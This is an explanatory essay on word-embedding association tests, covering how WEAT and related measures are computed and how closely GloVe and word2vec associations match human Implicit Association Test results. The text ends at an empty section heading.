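# Word-Embedding Association Tests as Evidence That Models Absorb Human Associations

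## What do word vectors and implicit association tests each measure?

A word-embedding association test measures how closely a computer model of language links one group of words with another. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, called a word vector or word embedding, which an algorithm computes from the contexts where the word appears in text. The test borrows its design, and usually its word lists, from the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which psychologists use to infer associations from how fast people sort words or pictures. Researchers compare the two sets of results to see whether models and people associate the same concepts.

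Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998) introduced the implicit association test (IAT) in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*. They had 32 students at the University of Washington sort the names of flowers and insects together with pleasant words such as "gift" and unpleasant ones such as "filth". The students answered about 167 milliseconds faster, on average, when flowers shared a response key with pleasant words than when insects did. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, looked up the same hundred words in GloVe, a set of vectors computed from 840 billion words of web text. The vectors for flowers were closer to those for pleasant words than the vectors for insects were. The effect size was 1.50, compared with 1.35 for the students, and anything above 0.8 is conventionally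 considered large.

GloVe was trained only on text, yet it reproduced the human preference for flowers over insects, which most people would attribute to scent, colour, stings and bites. What this shows about the model or about people depends on what the word-vector score and the implicit association test score each measure.

### From text to vectors

Word vectors rest on the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. Computer scientists usually trace it to two mid-twentieth-century linguists, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth, who wrote, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Harris observed that "oculist" shares nearly all its contexts with "eye-doctor" but only some with "lawyer", and that this overlap alone is enough to infer that "oculist" and "eye-doctor" are near-synonyms.

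In *What company do words keep?*, Brunila and LaViolette (2022) went back to the original writings of Harris and Firth and found that they meant different things by "company". Harris wanted an account of language that drew on nothing outside language. Firth, who had learned from the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski, counted the whole situation of speech as context, including the people and objects present. Word vectors follow Harris, since an algorithm that processes text has no access to the garden in which someone said "rose". Harris also saw that the method is limited because a shared context does not guarantee a shared meaning. His example was "bumped into a pole", which can describe a minor accident or a chance meeting with an East European.

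Cognitive scientists built the first computer models of this kind in the 1990s. The two methods behind most association tests came later. One is word2vec, which Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues developed at Google and described in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013). In its skip-gram version, every word starts with an arbitrary vector. The program moves through the text a few words at a time, uses the current word's vector to predict the words around it, and adjusts the vectors slightly whenever the prediction is poor. To save computation, it compares the true neighbours with a handful of randomly drawn words instead of the entire vocabulary, a shortcut called negative sampling. After enough text, two words that predict the same neighbours have similar vectors.

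*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) counts how often each word in a corpus occurs near each other word, then fits vectors from which those counts can be approximately recovered. In the paper's example, which uses a corpus of six billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" was about twelve times as likely to occur near "steam" as near "ice". The ratio was close to one for "water", which is related to both, and for "fashion", which is related to neither. GloVe's vectors encode the pattern of such ratios across the whole vocabulary, usually with 300 numbers per word.

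Compressing the counts into a few hundred numbers also lets two words end up close together even if they never occur together. Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues (2022), in *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, give the example of "immigrants" and "refugees", which can replace each other in a sentence and therefore get similar vectors. Similarly, the name of a flower can end up close to "happy" because both words appear near "wedding" or "spring", even if few writers call a flower happy. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues cite pilot work on free associations in which raw co-occurrence figures gave much weaker results than vectors did.

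Word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, with one vector per word, so each vector combines all of a word's senses. The insect list contains "fly" and "cricket", and the vector for "cricket" must largely reflect the sport. The tests therefore use groups of words, in the hope that unintended senses average out. The vectors also capture almost nothing about word order, a weakness that Mikolov and colleagues acknowledged. A sentence that denies that spiders are ugly still puts "spiders" and "ugly" close together. The vectors record associations in how words are used, whether in assertions, denials, jokes or fiction.

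Researchers generally compare two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them. It ignores the vectors' lengths and runs from 1, when they point in the same direction, through 0, when they are at right angles, to −1, when they point in opposite directions. Durrheim and colleagues interpret these three values as identical meaning, no relation and opposite meaning. The last interpretation needs some caution, because words of opposite meaning often occur in much the same sentences. Their article also notes that male and female words lie close together in an embedding, since both describe people. Cosine similarity is therefore better understood as similarity of use, and a single value means little on its own. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues acknowledge this and rely only on relative closeness, such as whether "tulip" is closer to the pleasant words than to the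 unpleasant ones, and by a wider margin than "maggot" is.

### The IAT step by step

A person taking an IAT sits at a computer with one finger on a left-hand key and another on a right-hand key. Words appear one at a time, and the person is told only to sort each into its category as quickly as possible, and is never asked for an opinion. The standard test has seven blocks of trials. *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji, 2003) gives the layout, which the table illustrates with flowers and insects.

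| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Flowers | Insects |
| 2 | 20 | Pleasant words | Unpleasant words |
| 3 | 20 | Flowers and pleasant words | Insects and unpleasant words |
| 4 | 40 | Flowers and pleasant words | Insects and unpleasant words |
| 5 | 20 | Insects | Flowers |
| 6 | 20 | Insects and pleasant words | Flowers and unpleasant words |
| 7 | 40 | Insects and pleasant words | Flowers and unpleasant words |

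Blocks 3 and 4 are the compatible pairing, in which categories that most people associate share a key. Blocks 6 and 7 are the incompatible pairing. If "tulip" already brings something pleasant to mind, the two left-key categories in Block 3 behave almost like one category, which makes the task easy. In Block 6 the same association favours the wrong key, so the person must slow down or make mistakes. In the 1998 data, students did the compatible task about as fast as they sorted a single pair of categories and were considerably slower only on the incompatible one, which fits this account well. Averaged over the flower test and a companion test of musical instruments against weapons, the gap in response time between the pairings was 223 milliseconds for students who began with the compatible pairing and 129 for those who began with the incompatible one. Because order matters, half of the participants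 normally start with the incompatible pairing.

The test usually produces a D score, which is the difference between a person's average response times under the two pairings, divided by the standard deviation of all their response times in both. Suppose one person averages 700 milliseconds on the compatible pairing and 850 on the incompatible, with a standard deviation of 300. D is 150/300, or 0.5. A slower person with averages of 1,000 and 1,300 and a standard deviation of 600 also scores 0.5, although the raw gap is twice as large. Greenwald and colleagues adopted this scaling because slow responders tend to show larger gaps regardless of their associations. Using data from a public website, they found that the older scores correlated with a person's general slowness at between .16 and .30, while D scores hardly correlated with it at all. The scoring rules also discard responses slower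 than ten seconds, exclude people who answer more than a tenth of the trials in under 300 milliseconds because they are just hitting keys, and treat errors as slower responses.

### Implicit and explicit attitudes

An explicit attitude is one that people report when asked. After the computer task, the students in the 1998 study marked their feelings on a drawing of a thermometer numbered from 0 to 99, and placed flowers 51 points above insects on average. The IAT is supposed to reveal implicit attitudes, a term psychologists have used in two ways. The 1998 paper described implicit attitudes as automatic evaluations that shape what people do without their being aware of it. In *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021) recommend using "implicit" to mean only that the measurement is indirect, which leaves open whether the attitude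 is unconscious. This usage is safer when comparing IAT results with word vectors, because word vectors are neither conscious nor unconscious.

Implicit and explicit measures can show the same average preference in a group but correlate only weakly across its members. The students as a group preferred flowers on both measures, but the correlation between their IAT results and their stated feelings averaged only .19 over the flower and instrument tests. This may be partly because nearly everyone likes flowers better than insects, which leaves little variation to correlate. On the website, the correlation depended heavily on the topic. Under the scoring then in use, it was .11 for attitudes to young and old people and .69 for attitudes to George Bush and Al Gore, the candidates in the 2000 US presidential election.

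This complicates the comparison with vectors. People compose text deliberately, so it looks like self-report, but the vectors also pick up regularities that no writer meant to express. It is therefore not obvious in advance which of the two human measures the vectors should resemble. The flower example does not show which, because both measures favour flowers by a wide margin.

### One mind against many writers

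The two instruments differ most in whom they measure. Each IAT score belongs to one person, while an embedding pools the writing of a very large number of people, whom researchers cannot then separate. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues compare this to measuring the average association across everyone who contributed to the corpus, without seeing how those people vary, and they call their tests "loosely analogous to population-level IATs".

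In a second experiment from the 1998 paper, sixteen Korean American and fifteen Japanese American students sorted Korean and Japanese surnames along with pleasant and unpleasant words. Each group was faster when its own names shared a key with the pleasant words. On the logarithmic scale used in the analysis, the Korean American students averaged 0.159 in favour of Korean names and the Japanese American students 0.144 in favour of Japanese names. The average across both groups is close to zero, which describes neither group. Vectors computed from the combined writings of two such communities could well show no preference, and a researcher who saw only the vectors could not tell whether the communities had opposite preferences or none.

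The population behind an embedding is also hard to specify, since nobody sampled it. People who publish more count for more, and Caliskan-Islam and colleagues suspect that their corpus was disproportionately American. However, the IAT itself is best supported as a measure of population averages. Greenwald and colleagues consider a single score too unstable to diagnose an individual but adequate for comparing groups. Pooling many people's writing therefore limits what vectors can be compared with, but does not make the comparison meaningless.

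The effect sizes have different meanings in the two tests. For the students, 1.35 is the average difference between the two pairings divided by the spread of that difference across 32 people. The 1.50 for GloVe uses the spread across 50 flower and insect names instead. Caliskan and Lewis, in *Social biases in word embeddings and their relation to human cognition*, describe words as the "participants" in the vector test. The larger GloVe figure therefore doesn't show that the preference for flowers is stronger in web text than among students.

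### Four claims about a match

A match between word vectors and human associations can mean several things, each requiring different evidence. The least demanding claim is that the model matches the direction of human associations. For example, people find flowers more pleasant than insects, and in GloVe, flower words are more closely associated with pleasant words than insect words are. One such agreement could be luck, since chance would produce it half the time, so support for the claim depends on how many tests agree and how varied they are. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues assert something close to this as their main result, but add that the associations are strong.

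A stronger claim is that the model matches the relative strength of human associations, so that concepts people separate sharply are also far apart in the vectors. Because the two effect sizes have different denominators, only their order across many tests can count as evidence. The students' effect size was larger for instruments over weapons (1.66) than for flowers over insects (1.35), and GloVe's effect sizes were in the same order (1.53 and 1.50). But GloVe's gap of 0.03 is weak evidence, and the vector test's maximum of 2.0 reduces the differences between strong associations.

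Both claims concern whole categories, and a category average cannot show whether the model also matches people word by word. Most people, for example, would presumably rather meet a dragonfly than a maggot. Vectors that ranked the maggot as more pleasant could still place insects as a group well below flowers and so pass the test. To support a word-by-word match, researchers need a human measurement for each word, such as a pleasantness rating, and must correlate it with the word's score in the embedding.

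The most ambitious claim is that the model has the same conceptual organization as people, meaning that its concepts stand in the same relations to one another and support the same inferences. Association scores provide only indirect evidence about this, because neither test records what kind of relation holds between two concepts. Someone who quickly pairs "bee" with "unpleasant" may be thinking of stings, but also knows that bees make honey and that a drawing of a bee is harmless. The IAT reduces all of this to a difference in milliseconds, and the embedding test reduces it to a difference between cosines. Two systems could therefore have the same scores for quite different reasons.

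## How is an embedding association test computed?

An embedding association test for flowers and insects starts with 2,500 cosine similarities, one for each pairing of the 50 flower and insect names with the 50 pleasant and unpleasant words, and reduces them to an effect size and a p-value. Caliskan and colleagues described this procedure, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), in the 2017 journal version of their paper comparing GloVe's associations with those of the Washington students.

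### From cosines to an effect size

The test needs four lists of words. Lists X and Y, which are equally long, hold the target words, here the names of flowers and insects. Lists A and B hold the attribute words, here pleasant and unpleasant ones. Each target word w gets an association score:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

If "tulip" has a mean similarity of 0.35 to the pleasant words and 0.05 to the unpleasant ones, its association score is 0.30. The test statistic is the difference between the two target lists' total scores:

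s(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over X − sum of s(y, A, B) over Y

The effect size uses means instead of totals and divides by the standard deviation of the scores of all the target words, flowers and insects together:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over X and Y combined

Suppose there are only four target words, with invented scores of 0.30 for "tulip", 0.20 for "rose", −0.10 for "wasp" and −0.20 for "maggot". The flowers average 0.25 and the insects −0.15, a difference of 0.40. The four scores lie 0.25, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.25 from their mean of 0.05, and the squares of these distances sum to 0.17. Dividing 0.17 by four, the number of words, and taking the square root gives the population standard deviation, 0.206. The difference of 0.40 divided by this standard deviation gives a d of about 1.94. Dividing 0.17 by three instead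 gives the sample standard deviation, 0.238, and a d of about 1.68.

Caliskan and colleagues write only "std-dev" in their formula, without saying whether they mean the sample or population standard deviation. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) specifies the sample version, while Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) use the population version in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*. The choice matters for four words, but for fifty the two results differ by only about 1%.

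### What the effect size measures

With the population formula, d cannot exceed 2. The standard deviation is calculated over both target lists, so the gap between flowers and insects increases it. When the lists are equally long, the variance of all the scores is the average variance within the lists plus the square of half the gap between their means. In the example, this is 0.0025 plus 0.20 squared, or 0.0425, which gives the standard deviation of 0.206 found above. The standard deviation is therefore always at least half the gap, so the gap divided by it is at most 2. Schröder and colleagues prove the same limit in a different way and show that d reaches it only when the words within each list have identical scores and the two lists' scores differ. The sample formula has a slightly lower maximum, 1.98 for fifty words and 1.73 for four.

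Effect sizes in psychology more often divide by the spread within the groups, which sets no upper limit on d. On that scale, the example's d would be 5.66 and GloVe's 1.50 for flowers and insects would be about 2.3, so the usual threshold of 0.8 for a large effect does not carry over exactly to WEAT. PsychWordVec's *Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) and Single-Category WEAT*, the manual page for a program that runs the test, offers this version but advises against it because a few words with similar scores can inflate the result.

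The effect size measures how cleanly the two lists separate relative to the spread of the scores, not how strong the association is. If every score in the example were ten times smaller (0.03, 0.02, −0.01 and −0.02), the gap would fall from 0.40 to 0.04, but the standard deviation would also fall tenfold, so d would still be 1.94. An embedding in which flowers are only slightly closer to pleasant words can therefore have the same effect size as one in which they are much closer.

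Two lists can separate completely and still have a lower d than lists with a smaller gap but less variation within each list. Scores of 0.90 and 0.10 for flowers and −0.10 and −0.90 for insects have a gap of 1.00, yet d is only 1.56 because the scores within each list vary widely. Schröder and colleagues found a similar reversal in DistilBERT, a small language model, when they compared stereotypically male and female job titles. A short list of titles separated the two groups more clearly than a longer list but had a lower effect size.

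Adding the same amount to every score also leaves d unchanged. If all four scores rise by 0.20, the score for "wasp" becomes 0.10 and the score for "maggot" becomes zero. No insect is then closer to the unpleasant words than to the pleasant ones, but d is still 1.94. A large d supports the claim that flowers are more pleasant than insects in the embedding, but it does not establish that insects are unpleasant. Researchers can recover some of the lost information by reporting the raw gap and the individual scores alongside d.

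### The permutation test

The p-value comes from reshuffling the target words. The researcher keeps the four scores, ignores which words are flowers and which are insects, and splits the words into two equal lists in all six possible ways.

| First list | Second list | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| tulip, rose | wasp, maggot | 0.80 |
| tulip, wasp | rose, maggot | 0.20 |
| tulip, maggot | rose, wasp | 0.00 |
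| rose, wasp | tulip, maggot | 0.00 |
| rose, maggot | tulip, wasp | −0.20 |
| wasp, maggot | tulip, rose | −0.80 |

The one-sided p-value is the share of splits that favour the first list at least as much as the real division does. Only the real division reaches 0.80, so p is 1/6, or about 0.17. The published formula counts only splits that exceed the observed value:

p = Pr[s(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, A, B) > s(X, Y, A, B)]

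Here Xᵢ and Yᵢ are the two lists in split i. Taken literally, the formula gives zero for the example, although a random split would produce the observed result one time in six. Caliskan and colleagues include ties in their written description ("observed (or greater)"), which is the sounder rule.

Two words per list allow only six splits, so the p-value cannot be below 1/6, however well the scores separate flowers from insects. Three words per list allow 20 splits and a minimum p-value of 0.05. Six per list, the fewest in the original tests, allow 924 splits and a minimum of about 0.001. With 25 flowers and 25 insects, there are about 126 trillion splits, too many to list, so programs draw a random sample of them.

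*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adapted the test to whole sentences and used sampling that could not yield a p-value below one in 100,000. The original p-value for flowers and insects was below one in ten million. According to the supplementary materials to the 2019 paper, Caliskan and colleagues obtained it by drawing 100,000 random splits, fitting a normal curve to the resulting test statistics and reading the p-value from the curve's tail. A value this small depends on the curve being accurate far beyond what 100,000 splits can check, so it is safer to read it as "very small" than as an exact probability.

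The paper is also inconsistent about which words are permuted. Caliskan and colleagues describe a random permutation of the attribute words, but their formula keeps the attribute sets A and B fixed and moves the target words between X and Y. In practice, researchers follow the formula. May and colleagues compute the probability over equal splits of the target words, and they describe the original calculation the same way. Permuting the attribute words would test a different hypothesis, that the division into pleasant and unpleasant words makes no difference to the result.

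### Words in place of people

In the 1998 experiment, a small p-value was evidence that the students' preference for flowers was not due to chance in which 32 students took part. In WEAT, words take the place of participants, so a small p-value means that a random division of the same words would rarely separate the scores as well as the division into flowers and insects does. It is not evidence that text from other writers, or another round of training, would produce the same association. Adding more flowers and insects to the lists would lower the p-value if the new words separated equally well, but a corpus ten times as large would not by itself lower it.

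Extending the result to flowers and insects not on the lists requires assuming that the listed words are representative, because psychologists chose them rather than drawing them at random from all flower and insect names. May and colleagues warn that associations found in sentence encoders may not hold beyond the words and sentences tested.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, object that WEAT treats each word's score as a single data point, although the score is an average of cosines that vary widely. To illustrate the problem, they simulated sixteen target words and two lists of eight attribute words, drawing every cosine from the same normal distribution so that no real association existed. They report that about 38% of 10,000 simulated samples had an effect size at least as extreme as 1.27. That figure is hard to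 reconcile with the set-up they describe, because an effect size that extreme should occur in about 1% of samples when the sixteen target words are interchangeable.

Their objection is stronger for the choice of attribute words. Every flower is compared with the same pleasant list, so one unusual item can raise all the flower scores. For example, the list includes "gift", and flowers are common gifts. Reshuffling flowers and insects cannot measure how much of the result depends on that word.

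### Relating each word to a fact

WEAT compares two lists of targets. To compare a single list with facts about the world, Caliskan and colleagues devised the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT). The list might contain occupations, and the fact about each might be the percentage of its workers who are women. Each word gets a normalized association score:

s(w, A, B) = [mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B] / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all x in A and B combined

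The paper also uses the symbol s(w, A, B) for this score, although the WEAT version has no denominator. The denominator here is the standard deviation of one target word's cosines across all the attribute words. Suppose "nurse" has cosines of 0.40 and 0.30 with two female words and 0.20 and 0.10 with two male words. The means differ by 0.20, the population standard deviation is 0.112, and the score is about 1.79. A linear regression then predicts the percentage of women in each occupation from its score and tests the null hypothesis that the two are unrelated. The evidence is the pattern across occupations, so one unusual word has little effect on the result.

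The normalization has the same side effect as in WEAT. An occupation with similarities of 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 would also score 1.79, even though it is barely related to any of the gender words. A high score means that the occupation is consistently closer to the female list, but the difference may be small.

Matching words to facts also takes some judgement. The vectors represent single words, but many official job titles have two or more, so Caliskan and colleagues shortened "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and dropped titles they could not shorten. In a similar test of first names, to filter out names such as "Will" that are also ordinary words, they measured how far each name's vector lay from the average of all the name vectors and removed the most distant fifth.

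### Distances and axes

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, used a measure that does not divide by any standard deviation. They averaged the vectors of words for men into one group vector, v₁, and those of words for women into another, v₂. They then compared the straight-line distance from each occupation or adjective to the two averages:

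relative norm difference = sum over words m of (‖m − v₁‖ − ‖m − v₂‖)

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. If "nurse" lies 1.10 from the average for men and 0.95 from the average for women, it contributes 0.15 to the total. A positive total means that the words are closer to the second group, here women. The formula is correct, but Garg and colleagues reverse the sign in one passage, where they describe the women's distance minus the men's and interpret a negative value as an association with men. Since a smaller distance means a closer association, a negative value would indicate an association with women.

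Because the measure does not divide by a standard deviation, it preserves the size of the gap and is not capped at 2. However, a word at right angles to both group averages may not score zero. An average of widely scattered vectors is shorter than an average of tightly clustered ones, and such a word lies closer to the shorter average. It would therefore seem to lean towards the more varied group unless the researcher first rescaled the two averages to equal length. The choice of distance seems to matter little in practice, since a version based on cosines correlated above 0.95 with the original in most of the cases that Garg and colleagues examined.

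Another approach is to measure where words fall along an axis in the embedding. Subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gives a direction that runs from female to male, and the cosine between that direction and a word's vector gives the word's position. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans built axes for gender, race and class in *The Geometry of Culture* (2018). On their gender axis, "nurse" and "nanny" lay towards the female end and "engineer" and "lawyer" towards the male end. They attribute the position of "nurse" to the contexts it shares with words such as "she" and "her". Durrheim and colleagues describe an axis of valence, or pleasantness, based on pairs such as "good" and "bad" or "love" and "hate".

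Axis projection is mathematically very close to WEAT. Schröder and colleagues show that the association score can be rewritten as

s(w, A, B) = cos(w, ā − b̄) × ‖ā − b̄‖

where ā and b̄ are the averages of the two attribute lists after every vector has been scaled to length one. The first factor is the word's position on an axis from b̄ to ā, and the second is the same for every word. Projection onto this axis therefore ranks words exactly as the association score does. It also yields the same d, because multiplying every score by a constant leaves d unchanged.

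Results can depend on how researchers build the axis. One common method takes the differences within several pairs, such as "she" minus "he" and "girl" minus "boy", and finds the single direction along which they vary most. Schröder and colleagues tried this with 25 gender pairs in the language model BERT. Two unusual pairs largely determined the direction, which matched the other 23 poorly.

An axis also captures only the distinction between its end words. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak give an example from earlier critics: "math" and "delicate" could be equally similar to "he" and "she", while "math" is near "scientific" and "delicate" is near "caring". The two words would then have the same position on an axis from "he" to "she", even though their neighbours carry opposite gender stereotypes.

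## How closely do word vectors reproduce implicit association test results?

*Modelling the IAT* (Lynott, Kansal and colleagues, 2012) compared the results of 16 IATs with plain word counts, five years before Caliskan and colleagues published WEAT. The tests used words instead of pictures and included the flower and instrument tests from the 1998 experiment, as well as others on race, obesity, gender roles, alcohol and doping in sport. The counts came from Web 1T, a collection of five-word sequences from over a trillion words of web pages that Google had indexed by 2006.

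For the flower test, the researchers counted how often "flower" occurred near each pleasant word and "insect" near each unpleasant word, with at most three words in between. They divided this total by the total for the opposite pairings. A ratio above 1 means that writers favour the pairing that most people find easier. Across the 16 tests, the ratio correlated with the human effect size at 0.78, or at 0.77 when the researchers took logarithms to reduce the influence of very common words. Either way, the ratio accounts for about 60% of the variation in the human results. Porshnev, Kiy and colleagues, a later team that included Lynott, cite the correlation as 0.79.

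A correlation of 0.78 is strong for such a crude method, but with only 16 tests, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.47 to 0.92. That interval assumes the tests are independent, but the same 32 students produced both the flower and the instrument results. Even a rough measure can also get much of the order right when effects are as far apart as these human effect sizes, which ranged from −0.49 to 3.65.

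Lynott and colleagues concluded that the IAT may measure shallow associations between words instead of personal attitudes. Someone who often reads "fat" near "stupid" could respond faster when the two share a key without believing that fat people are stupid. They cite an experiment with questions such as whether an apple can be green. Word co-occurrence predicted people's fast answers but not their slow ones, and the IAT requires fast answers. However, the correlation between IAT results and text doesn't show which of the two the IAT measures, because people who sincerely dislike something would produce the same pattern in their writing. Lynott and colleagues acknowledge that language may shape attitudes, express them or do both.

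### Eight tests in GloVe

Caliskan and colleagues replaced the counts with GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text. They looked for IATs that measured attitudes common across society and for which they could find suitable word lists. Eight IAT findings met both conditions. The first condition rules out tests such as the one with Korean and Japanese surnames, where two groups of students had opposite preferences.

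The researchers took the word lists from the earlier psychological studies but had to shorten some of them. Of the 50 African American names in the 1998 materials, 18 were too rare in the web text to use, so the researchers dropped them and removed 18 of the 50 European American names at random to keep the lists equal. The remaining African American names are therefore the more common ones, and how common a name is may itself matter. According to van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, name frequency accounts for the link between word-embedding association scores and racial animus across metropolitan areas.

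The table shows the eight human results next to those for GloVe and for word2vec vectors trained on about 100 billion words of news.

| Comparison | People | Human d | GloVe d | word2vec d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers/insects, pleasant/unpleasant | 32 | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Instruments/weapons, pleasant/unpleasant | 32 | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American/African American names, pleasant/unpleasant | 26 | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
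| Male/female names, career/family | 39,000 | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics/arts, male/female words | 28,000 | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science/arts, male/female words | 91 | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental/physical disease, temporary/permanent | 135 | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young/old people's names, pleasant/unpleasant | 43,000 | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

Caliskan and colleagues also ran two tests on names from a field experiment in which economists sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview, and GloVe placed their names closer to pleasant words (d = 1.50 and 1.28 with two word lists). There are no response times to compare with the results of these tests or with the team's comparison of occupation words and employment figures.

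All eight GloVe results have the same direction as the human ones, and even the weakest is statistically significant (p = 0.018). If each direction were decided by a coin toss, all eight would match about once in 256 attempts. The tests aren't fully independent, because the flower and instrument tests use the same pleasant and unpleasant words, and the two tests involving the arts share seven of their eight arts words. Luck is still an unlikely explanation for the whole set.

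At least one of the matches may simply reflect how the test words are commonly used. In the disease test, people associated mental illness with temporary things and physical illness with permanent ones. But the words for mental illness are "sad", "hopeless", "gloomy", "tearful", "miserable" and "depressed", most of which can describe a passing mood. The words for permanence include "chronic", which English speakers use mainly for illnesses. GloVe could reproduce the human result from this usage without any broader association between mental illness and impermanence, and the participants may have relied on the same usage.

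With word2vec, seven of the eight results keep their direction, but the effect disappears in the test of young and old people's names (−0.08). Caliskan and colleagues attribute this to short lists of fairly rare names; the old people's names include "Mortimer" and "Wilbert". They describe all the other word2vec effects as large, but the effect size of 0.58 for European American and African American names is well below the conventional threshold of 0.8. The choice of vectors made a large difference to the results for names but little difference to those for flowers, instruments or the arts.

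### The order of the effects

If GloVe also matched the relative strength of human associations, those that are strongest in people would tend to have the highest WEAT scores. The table gives no sign of this. Let h stand for each human effect size and g for the corresponding GloVe effect size. The human values average 1.2025 and the GloVe values 1.3925, so the correlation between them is

r = sum of (h − 1.2025)(g − 1.3925) / √[sum of (h − 1.2025)² × sum of (g − 1.3925)²]

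= −0.074 / √(0.767 × 0.372) ≈ −0.14

The word2vec column does no better, with a correlation of about −0.18.

Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of numbers directly, but the order of the tests agrees no better than the values do, with a rank correlation of −0.02.

Most of the disagreement comes from one test, the association of men with careers and women with family, which has the smallest human effect in the table (0.72) and the largest GloVe effect (1.81). Excluding it changes the correlation from −0.14 across all eight tests to 0.53 across the other seven. There is no good reason to exclude it, but such a large change shows that the estimate is unstable. The 95% confidence interval for all eight tests runs from about −0.77 to 0.63, so the data are compatible with a fairly strong relationship in either direction.

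The narrow range of effects is a further problem. The human effect sizes in the table all lie between 0.72 and 1.66, whereas those in the collection that Lynott and colleagues used spanned more than four units. WEAT's maximum of about 2 also compresses the GloVe results. *Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data* (Bhatia and Walasek, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.26 for the four tests that use pleasant and unpleasant words, and the GloVe figures in the table give the same value. With only four points, however, this correlation is almost uninformative. Testing whether word vectors reproduce the strength of human associations requires many more topics, including some on which people have only a slight preference.

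### Ninety-five topics

Bhatia and Walasek used about 200,000 complete responses to 95 tests from Project Implicit, which runs a large public website for IATs. Each test compares two concepts on a scale from good to bad. The pairs include dogs and cats, television and books, astrology and science, and Denzel Washington and Tom Cruise. For each test, they averaged the participants' D scores and tried to predict the average from word2vec vectors trained on a large corpus of news articles.

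They first used WEAT with the pleasant and unpleasant words from the 1998 experiment, but without dividing by the standard deviation. They had found that this division obscured differences between tests, as one would expect, since it discards the size of the gap. Their WEAT scores accounted for 13% of the variation between topics in average D scores (R² = 0.13). This corresponds to a correlation of 0.36, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

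Sampling error in the human data can explain little of the shortfall, because the tests averaged about 2,100 responses each and the average D scores should therefore be quite precise. A more likely problem is that 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words measure pleasantness poorly. To improve the measure, Bhatia and Walasek used a study in which people had rated 13,915 English words for valence from 1 to 9. They first replaced the original lists with the ten most positive and ten most negative words, but the results were poor. The most negative words were "pedophile" and "rapist", so closeness to this list may have depended more on subject matter than on unpleasantness. When they instead divided all the rated words into positive and negative halves, R² rose to 0.20.

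Their best method, the Valence Estimation Model, does not use cosine similarity at all. It predicts a word's rating from the 300 numbers in its vector:

V(w) = β₀ + β₁w₁ + β₂w₂ + … + β₃₀₀w₃₀₀

Here w₁ to w₃₀₀ are the numbers in the vector, and a regression on the rated words finds the weights β. To test the regression, the researchers repeatedly fitted the weights on nine tenths of the words and predicted the ratings of the rest, which gave an R² of 0.62. They then applied the weights to the concepts in each IAT. For dogs and cats, the prediction is the difference between their estimated valences.

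These predictions had an R² of 0.26 with the average D scores, twice the figure for WEAT. The correlation was 0.51, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.65. (Bhatia and Walasek report degrees of freedom that imply 93 tests, not 95.) The improvement was specific to valence. The same kind of model predicted the IAT results less well when trained on ratings of arousal or of particular emotions such as anger and fear. For the four tests from the GloVe table, the valence model raised the correlation from 0.26 to 0.58, but four tests are too few to show much.

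The vectors evidently contain more information about valence than WEAT extracts. However, the valence model needs human ratings to find that information, so its success does not show how well text alone reproduces human associations. The WEAT figure of 0.13 is the fairer measure of that. The final weights were also fitted to all the rated words, including any IAT concepts among them. The model predicted valence well for words outside its training set (R² = 0.62), which suggests that this overlap was not the main reason for its success.

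The valence model predicted results much better for IATs with word stimuli (R² = 0.55, a correlation of about 0.74) than for those with pictures (R² = 0.12). Pictures have no word vectors, so Bhatia and Walasek had used the name of the concept instead, such as "old people" for pictures of older faces. When they later asked participants to suggest words for the concepts in the picture tests, the overall R² rose to 0.32. They had not planned this analysis, but it suggests that the choice of words caused part of the gap.

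In one picture test comparing Pepsi and Coke, participants favoured Coke on average, but the model predicted a preference for Pepsi. "Coke" also means cocaine and a fuel made from coal, and Bhatia and Walasek suspect that these senses lowered its estimated valence. The pictures showed participants that "Coke" meant the drink, but a static embedding gives the word one vector for all its uses. The error therefore does not show that writers prefer Pepsi.

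The model also failed to reproduce the age result, favouring old people over young people, whereas participants favoured the young. Bhatia and Walasek attribute this to their use of single, uncommon phrases. But Caliskan and colleagues had used lists of first names, and their word2vec vectors, also computed from news, showed no preference for the young either. GloVe vectors computed from a larger web corpus did show one with the same kind of names. The way newspapers write about age may therefore be part of the cause, though neither team tested this.

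### What people report about their attitudes

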